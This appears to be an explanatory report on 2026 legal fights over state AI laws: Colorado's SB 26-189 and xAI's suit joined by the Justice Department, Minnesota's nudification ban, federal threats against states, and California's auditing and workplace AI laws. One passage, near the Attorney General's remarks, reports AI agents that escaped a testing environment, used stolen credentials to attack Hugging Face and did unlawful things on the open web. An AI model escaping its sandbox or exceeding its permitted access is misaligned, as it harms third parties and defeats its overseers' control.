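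In May the legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189, which applies from January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions on jobs, loans, insurance, health care, education and some other services, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Companies must tell people when they use such a system to make a decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. People can ask to correct wrong data, and can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give their business customers documentation on a system's intended uses, limits and known risks.

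Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, and through 2029 companies get a chance to fix a violation before they face a penalty. Someone who loses a job because of a biased system has a right to an explanation but cannot sue under the law. The law's emphasis on notices and explanations makes the Justice Department's original argument harder to apply, because an employer can tell an applicant that software scored her without changing anyone's score.

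The court has done almost nothing since April. When the Clearinghouse last updated its docket on November 16, the only new entry was a lawyer's withdrawal from the case on October 2. xAI had not requested an injunction or amended its complaint to address SB 26-189. xAI's 28 days do not start until Colorado adopts final rules, and it is unclear whether the state had done so by November 16.

The April order could make the new law largely voluntary for a time. If the pause is still in place on January 1, companies will have legal duties under SB 26-189, but Weiser will not be able to act on violations that occur before the cutoff, even after the pause ends. The Justice Department's complaint challenges a statute that Colorado has repealed. Courts usually dismiss such claims as moot unless the replacement does the same harm, so the department would probably have to write a new complaint.

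### How far the lawsuit caused the repeal

Going by the dates, the lawsuit looks decisive. Colorado's legislators had failed to agree on substantive changes to the act in August 2025, but they replaced it within weeks of the Justice Department joining xAI's case.

But legislators already had a deadline, because the old act was due to apply on June 30 and Colorado's regular session ends in May. Spring was their last chance to change it without another special session. Governor Jared Polis had been asking for changes long before the suit, and Jenner & Block wrote that Weiser also had reservations about the act. The April 27 order mentions a possible replacement, so everyone in the case knew one might be coming.

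The law firm Proskauer read the suit as a sign of growing concern that efforts to amend the act would not succeed before June 30. On that reading, the difficulty of changing the law was at least part of the reason for the lawsuit.

The pause also weakens the case that the lawsuit was the main cause. Once Weiser had agreed not to enforce the act, June 30 mattered much less, and legislators who liked the act could have waited for the court, but the legislature replaced it anyway. The suit may still have influenced legislators by giving the act's supporters reason to fear that a judge would strike down all of it, which would make a narrower law look like a reasonable compromise. The contents of SB 26-189 don't show which explanation is right, because businesses had complained for two years about many of the duties that xAI challenged in court.

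The lawsuit probably strengthened an existing push and may have affected how much of the act survived. The federal government's contribution is harder to identify because it joined only shortly before the legislature acted, and xAI had already raised an equal protection claim. Federal support did make the threat more serious, since the department has more lawyers and an exemption for one company would not have satisfied it.

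### Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

Minnesota's law, House File 1606, is a more awkward target for the administration. It bars the owners of websites, apps and other software from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) explains that this means making a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original photo did not show. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. Only one legislator voted against the bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it in May, and it took effect on August 1.

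xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later. Some accounts give the date of that request as the date of the suit. It relied only on the First Amendment, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

xAI accepted that the state could ban people from distributing AI-generated nudes of others without consent, Fortune (2026) reported, but objected that the law also covered a great deal of protected speech. Its complaint included satirical pictures of Trump and Musk in scant clothing and said "the examples are endless", according to MPR News (2026). Its lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court that the law had no exceptions for consent, art or parody, so Minnesota could punish xAI "for allowing a user to nudify themselves". The company also argued that a platform would be liable even if it did not know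 what a user was doing. Dunn suggested that legislators could fix the law by focusing on consent and distribution and by protecting platforms that acted in good faith.

Minnesota's lawyers answered that xAI's own rules against such images had not worked. Assistant Attorney General Janine Kimble said the company was still reporting tens of thousands of users who made them, and that a victim could do nothing until somebody had seen the image and reported it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children, in the 11 days after xAI launched a photo-editing feature in December 2025. Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) reports that the state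 also asked the judge to dismiss the suit, partly because xAI was relying on other people's rights.

Judge Donovan Frank refused the emergency order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months after Walz signed the bill, which suggested that the harm was not urgent. He also held that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). Five days later he refused to freeze the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

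The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, disagreed. On October 2 it put the law on hold during the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, so it is unclear which argument persuaded the judges. The order is still an encouraging sign for xAI, because appeals judges normally consider a challenger's chance of winning before granting a pause. News reports described a pause on the whole law, but it may cover only xAI, because the company had asked the lower court to bar enforcement only against itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of July 31.

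### What the department told the Minnesota court

The Justice Department filed its statement of interest on August 18, the day before the injunction hearing. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signed it. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department took no position on whether Frank should block the law. Frank refused to block it, and *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) called the ruling a defeat for the department too. That slightly overstates the department's loss, although the filing plainly favored xAI.

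Most of the filing compares Minnesota's law with federal laws on the same subject, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025. That act requires platforms to remove a flagged image within 48 hours. The department said federal law applies only to people who act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern and, for adults, covers only images made without consent. It said House File 1606 has none of these limits. It also objected that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh and the breast, so the law could cover an AI-generated picture of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool".

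A state law is not invalid merely because it bans more than federal law does, and The Next Web's account of the filing mentions no claim that federal law preempts Minnesota's. The comparison with federal law was more useful to xAI's free speech argument. If Congress could tackle the same abuse with a narrower law, a judge might conclude that Minnesota had restricted more speech than it needed to. The example of the shirtless man supports the same argument, although a court could read "breast" narrowly enough to exclude him.

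Minnesota has a good argument that the two laws serve different purposes. The federal 48-hour rule applies after someone has posted an image and someone else has complained. Minnesota wants to stop software from making the image at all, because by the time a platform removes a fake nude of a teenager, her classmates may already have copied it. A judge who accepted this argument would give less weight to the narrower federal law, though Minnesota would still have to explain why it left out an exception for consenting adults.

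The department also cited Trump's AI orders and warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security". This adds little to its legal argument. A developer can remove a feature that undresses people in photographs without falling behind China, unless the risk of penalties leads it to withdraw image editing altogether.

### Child safety and the exception in the order

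When Trump signed the order, David Sacks said the administration would not push back on state child safety measures. Minnesota's law protects adults as well as children, but the state defends it partly as a measure against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Justice Department said in its filing that it shared the state's goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery and objected only to how Minnesota had written the law.

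The filing does not breach the order, because the child safety exception in section 8(b) applies only to the White House's recommendation to Congress. But the filing is much harder to reconcile with what Sacks told the public. The department's examples mostly concerned adults, such as a man who makes a nude image of himself. The department could have asked the court to preserve the ban for images of children while questioning the rest, but the published accounts mention no such request.

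The Minnesota case also shows the limits of Pfefferkorn's prediction that officials would spare state laws on AI-generated abuse images. She had in mind laws that mostly punish people who make or share the images, but House File 1606 puts the burden on the companies that supply the tools, whether or not they meant to help. The department gave more weight to protecting AI developers from a strict state rule than to protecting children, although it did not ask the judge to block the law.

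### Joining a suit, advising a court and suing a state

News reports often said that the department was "backing" xAI in both states, but its legal position in the two cases was very different.

| Form of action | Where the department used it | Is the United States a party? | What it needs | If the company drops its case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Colorado, April 2026 | Yes | An existing lawsuit and a right to join it | It can try to continue with its own claims |
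| Statement of interest | Minnesota, August 2026 | No | An existing lawsuit that affects federal interests | Its involvement ends with the case |
| Direct suit | Apparently no state AI law before September 2026 | Yes, as the plaintiff | Standing and a legal right to sue | Not applicable |

xAI's choice of claims probably explains much of the difference. In Colorado it had made an equal protection claim, which let the department use the Civil Rights Act to join. In Minnesota it made only a free speech claim, so that route was closed. The department would have needed the judge's permission, or another statute, to become a party. A statement of interest was easier, because federal law lets the department send a lawyer to represent the government's interests in any pending case.

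Joining the Colorado case also gave the department more power than it had in Minnesota. The Civil Rights Act entitles the United States to the same relief as if it had started the case, so the department could ask for an order protecting every developer. The department also had a say in the agreement that paused the Colorado act. In Minnesota, it could not have objected to a settlement between xAI and Ellison.

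It is unclear whether the task force handled either filing. The department's press release on Colorado did not mention the task force, and the department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the intervention was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*). The release quoted Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division, and Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Civil Rights Division. The Civil Division has a seat on the task force. The Civil Rights Division is not on the memo's list, although the Attorney General could have added it later.

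The task force is more closely linked to the Minnesota filing, which Woodward signed, because his job as Associate Attorney General makes him its vice chair. But that job also includes supervising much of the department's ordinary civil litigation, so his signature doesn't prove that the task force was involved. Since the members all work elsewhere in the department, a filing could come out of the task force's discussions without naming it. Both filings cited Trump's AI policy, and the task force probably played some part in them.

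Neither filing was a lawsuit by the task force, which does not appear to have brought one before September 2026. Baker Botts had expected the task force to move methodically, starting with a referral from the Commerce Department. Commerce had not published its list when the Justice Department intervened in Colorado, so the Justice Department did not need a published referral to act. Its gun-law suits in July also showed it was willing to sue states in its own name.

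## The September 2026 threats to sue states

It is unclear whether the Trump administration made any new threat in September 2026 to sue a state over its AI laws. No known official document or major news report from that month identifies an official who made such a threat, a state that received one or a law that was targeted. Federal officials may still have threatened states privately, since letters to governors and state attorneys general do not always become public.

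### The threat already in the order

The administration had been threatening states in general terms since before Trump signed the order. Jacobs's *White House threatens states with lawsuits over AI regulation* is about the draft order of November 2025. In February 2026, Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* reported that the administration "plans to sue states" over their AI laws, including on interstate commerce grounds. It added that the order's effect on new legislation depended on each state's politics.

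The Center for American Progress argued that the order's power came mainly from such threats. The prospect of a lawsuit or a funding cut, it said, could "coerce and deter states" from passing or enforcing AI laws. If so, the order could deter states even if the Justice Department never won a case.

The department has a practical reason to threaten a lawsuit without filing it. If it sued California over SB 53 and lost on its interstate commerce claim, every other state with a similar law could cite the ruling. Until a judge rules, state lawyers have to estimate the risk themselves, and cautious ones may advise against a bill that would probably survive in court.

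But threats lose force when they aren't carried out, and a summary of Levy's *States push forward with targeted AI regulations despite Trump's warning*, published in June, said the White House had not followed through on its threats to sue states or withhold funding. The department had joined xAI's case against Colorado by then, so the claim about lawsuits holds only for those the federal government started itself. A state could reasonably conclude that its risk was greatest when a company was ready to sue first.

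### What a specific threat would have added

The Justice Department could already sue states without the order. In June 2025, six months before the order, the department sued New York over the Protect Our Courts Act, which limits immigration arrests at or near the state's courthouses. The department argued that the act violated the Supremacy Clause by obstructing federal immigration enforcement. A federal judge dismissed the case that November.

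In the New York case, the department could at least point to federal immigration statutes that it said the state was obstructing, but it has no comparable statute on AI. The order set up a committee to look for cases and instructed the department to bring them, but gave it no new legal claim. A threat in September would have signaled that a state was near the top of the department's list, but would not have made the department more likely to win.

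A state that received a threat could not have done much quickly. Its attorney general might have agreed to hold off enforcement, as Colorado's did in April, but repealing the law would have required the legislature, and most state legislatures have finished their regular sessions by September. The state would probably also have struggled to challenge the threat in court, because a letter does not suspend a law or take away money.

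California's position was unusual because its governor still had bills to decide on. In even-numbered years the legislature finishes at the end of August, and the governor has until September 30 to sign or veto the bills it has passed. Federal officials who objected to one of those bills in September could have asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, but legislators could no longer rewrite it. California enacted so many AI laws that month because of this schedule, so their timing is not evidence that Newsom was responding to a threat.

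### The Attorney General's remarks

Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke publicly about AI at least twice in September, and the published accounts of those remarks mention no threat to a state. On September 15 he told reporters at the White House that "there's a lot of criminal laws" that apply to AI and that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with the technology who broke them. According to Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026), he added that he did not believe regulating AI was the department's role.

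On September 27, Attorney General Blanche rejected calls for new AI regulation after AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had reportedly targeted federal government websites. In his view, existing laws already let the Justice Department prosecute bad actors (Bacall, 2026, *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws*).

Blanche was answering questions about federal action, but his reasoning also applies to state laws. If existing criminal law is enough, state requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports add costs for little benefit, which is close to the order's complaint. But prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, and a criminal case generally requires proof of a person's state of mind, which is hard to show when a developer did not intend or foresee what its agent did. Frontier AI laws are meant to make companies look for such risks before they release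 a model.

That problem had recently become less hypothetical. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), Hugging Face reported on July 16 that an unknown party was attacking it. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break in. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open web and done dangerous and unlawful things.

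The Illinois office blamed the way companies train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalizes it for failing, which can lead the model to take reckless steps to finish a task. The Illinois attorney general was among the state attorneys general who appealed to Congress on September 24. The incidents would have made a lawsuit against a state AI safety law harder to defend politically, but they would have had little effect on most of the legal questions.

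### California's auditing laws

On September 9 Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as bodies that can assess AI systems and models. Assembly Bill 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, auditors must register before carrying out a covered audit.

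Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that a covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An audit that a company commissions for its own purposes therefore seems to fall outside both laws. The article mentions no new requirement for developers to hire an auditor. The laws may have their main effect later, if California requires audits, as Illinois has done for large frontier developers.

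The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could fragment regulation further. The order makes a similar complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The association's argument has some merit, because an auditing firm might have to qualify separately in each state that copied California. It would be weaker if states recognized one another's auditors, since a common pool of qualified firms could make it cheaper to comply with several states' laws.

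OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. The Justice Department had so far joined disputes over state AI laws only to support a company that was already suing, and OpenAI would be an awkward plaintiff against auditing laws it had publicly backed. The department could look for another plaintiff, such as an auditing firm that did not want to register, or sue on its own.

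It would also have to explain the hurry, because the ban on unregistered auditors starts 19 days before Trump's term ends, and a court might well decide that a challenge in 2026 was premature. The criteria for verification organizations could cause disputes sooner, but they impose less on developers than SB 53 already does.

Xinhua reported that Newsom vetoed a broader bill on frontier AI in 2024, saying it would impose strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. When he signed the auditing laws, his office said he also wanted robust national regulation.

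### The laws of September 30

Newsom signed a larger group of AI laws on the last day of the month. Employers in California may not rely only on AI when they discipline or fire someone. They must disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination, and may not use workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) also lists a rule against lawyers handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI, and one protecting doctors' freedom to use their own judgment when a clinical AI tool advises them. Public colleges and universities must train students and staff on AI.

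Most of these laws regulate people who use AI at work rather than the companies that develop it. A California hospital can buy the same diagnostic tool as a Texas hospital, as long as it lets its doctors disagree with the tool, so it is hard to argue that California is dictating how developers build models for the rest of the country. The laws could still count as "onerous" under the order, which does not limit that label to laws on developers.

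The layoff disclosure is probably the easiest of these rules to attack in court. An employer that cuts jobs because sales have fallen, while also introducing AI, may object to telling the public that AI was the cause. It could argue that California is making it state a disputed conclusion, and courts have been less willing to uphold such requirements than duties to report plain facts. California could answer that an employer knows why it dismissed its workers.

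Newsom presented the laws as a contrast with Washington. "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House," he said, mocking an executive order that Trump had signed the day before. The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord. Newsom responded by ordering that the technology still be called artificial intelligence in California.

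His remark is the closest thing to a state's reply that month, although he was responding to the name change and not to a known threat to sue. It suggests that he would probably have resisted such a threat, since a Democratic governor willing to ridicule the president while signing several AI laws had little political reason to withdraw them at the Justice Department's request.

### October to December

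States continued to sue AI companies. In October, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. They accused the company of concealing ChatGPT's risks to public safety (Nagle, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*).

The lawsuits reveal a gap in the order. States usually bring claims about misleading the public under general consumer protection laws, which apply to chatbots just as they do to cars and medicines. The order directs the task force to challenge state AI laws, and a decades-old ban on deception is hard to describe as an AI law. Even if the department defeated every state AI statute, attorneys general could still use these older laws against developers. The cost to companies might be less predictable, because a general ban on deception does not specify which safety information a developer must publish.

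The separate task force on AI misuse that Dille reported in November fits Blanche's position that existing law is enough. It is unclear how the new group relates to the task force that challenges state laws, or whether the two share staff.

The November elections may have made lawsuits more attractive to the administration. Government Executive, which carried Dille's report, said that Democrats would take control of Congress in 2027. A preemption law on the White House's terms would then be harder to pass, and lawsuits would be one of the few ways left to remove a state AI law against the state's wishes.

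Even so, the federal government is not known to have filed a lawsuit of its own against a state AI law between September and early December. The summary of Addicting Info's October 26 overview mentions only the court fight over Colorado, but this is weak evidence because the summary also leaves out the Minnesota case, which was under way. It is also unclear whether any state changed a law or agreed not to enforce one because of the September threats.
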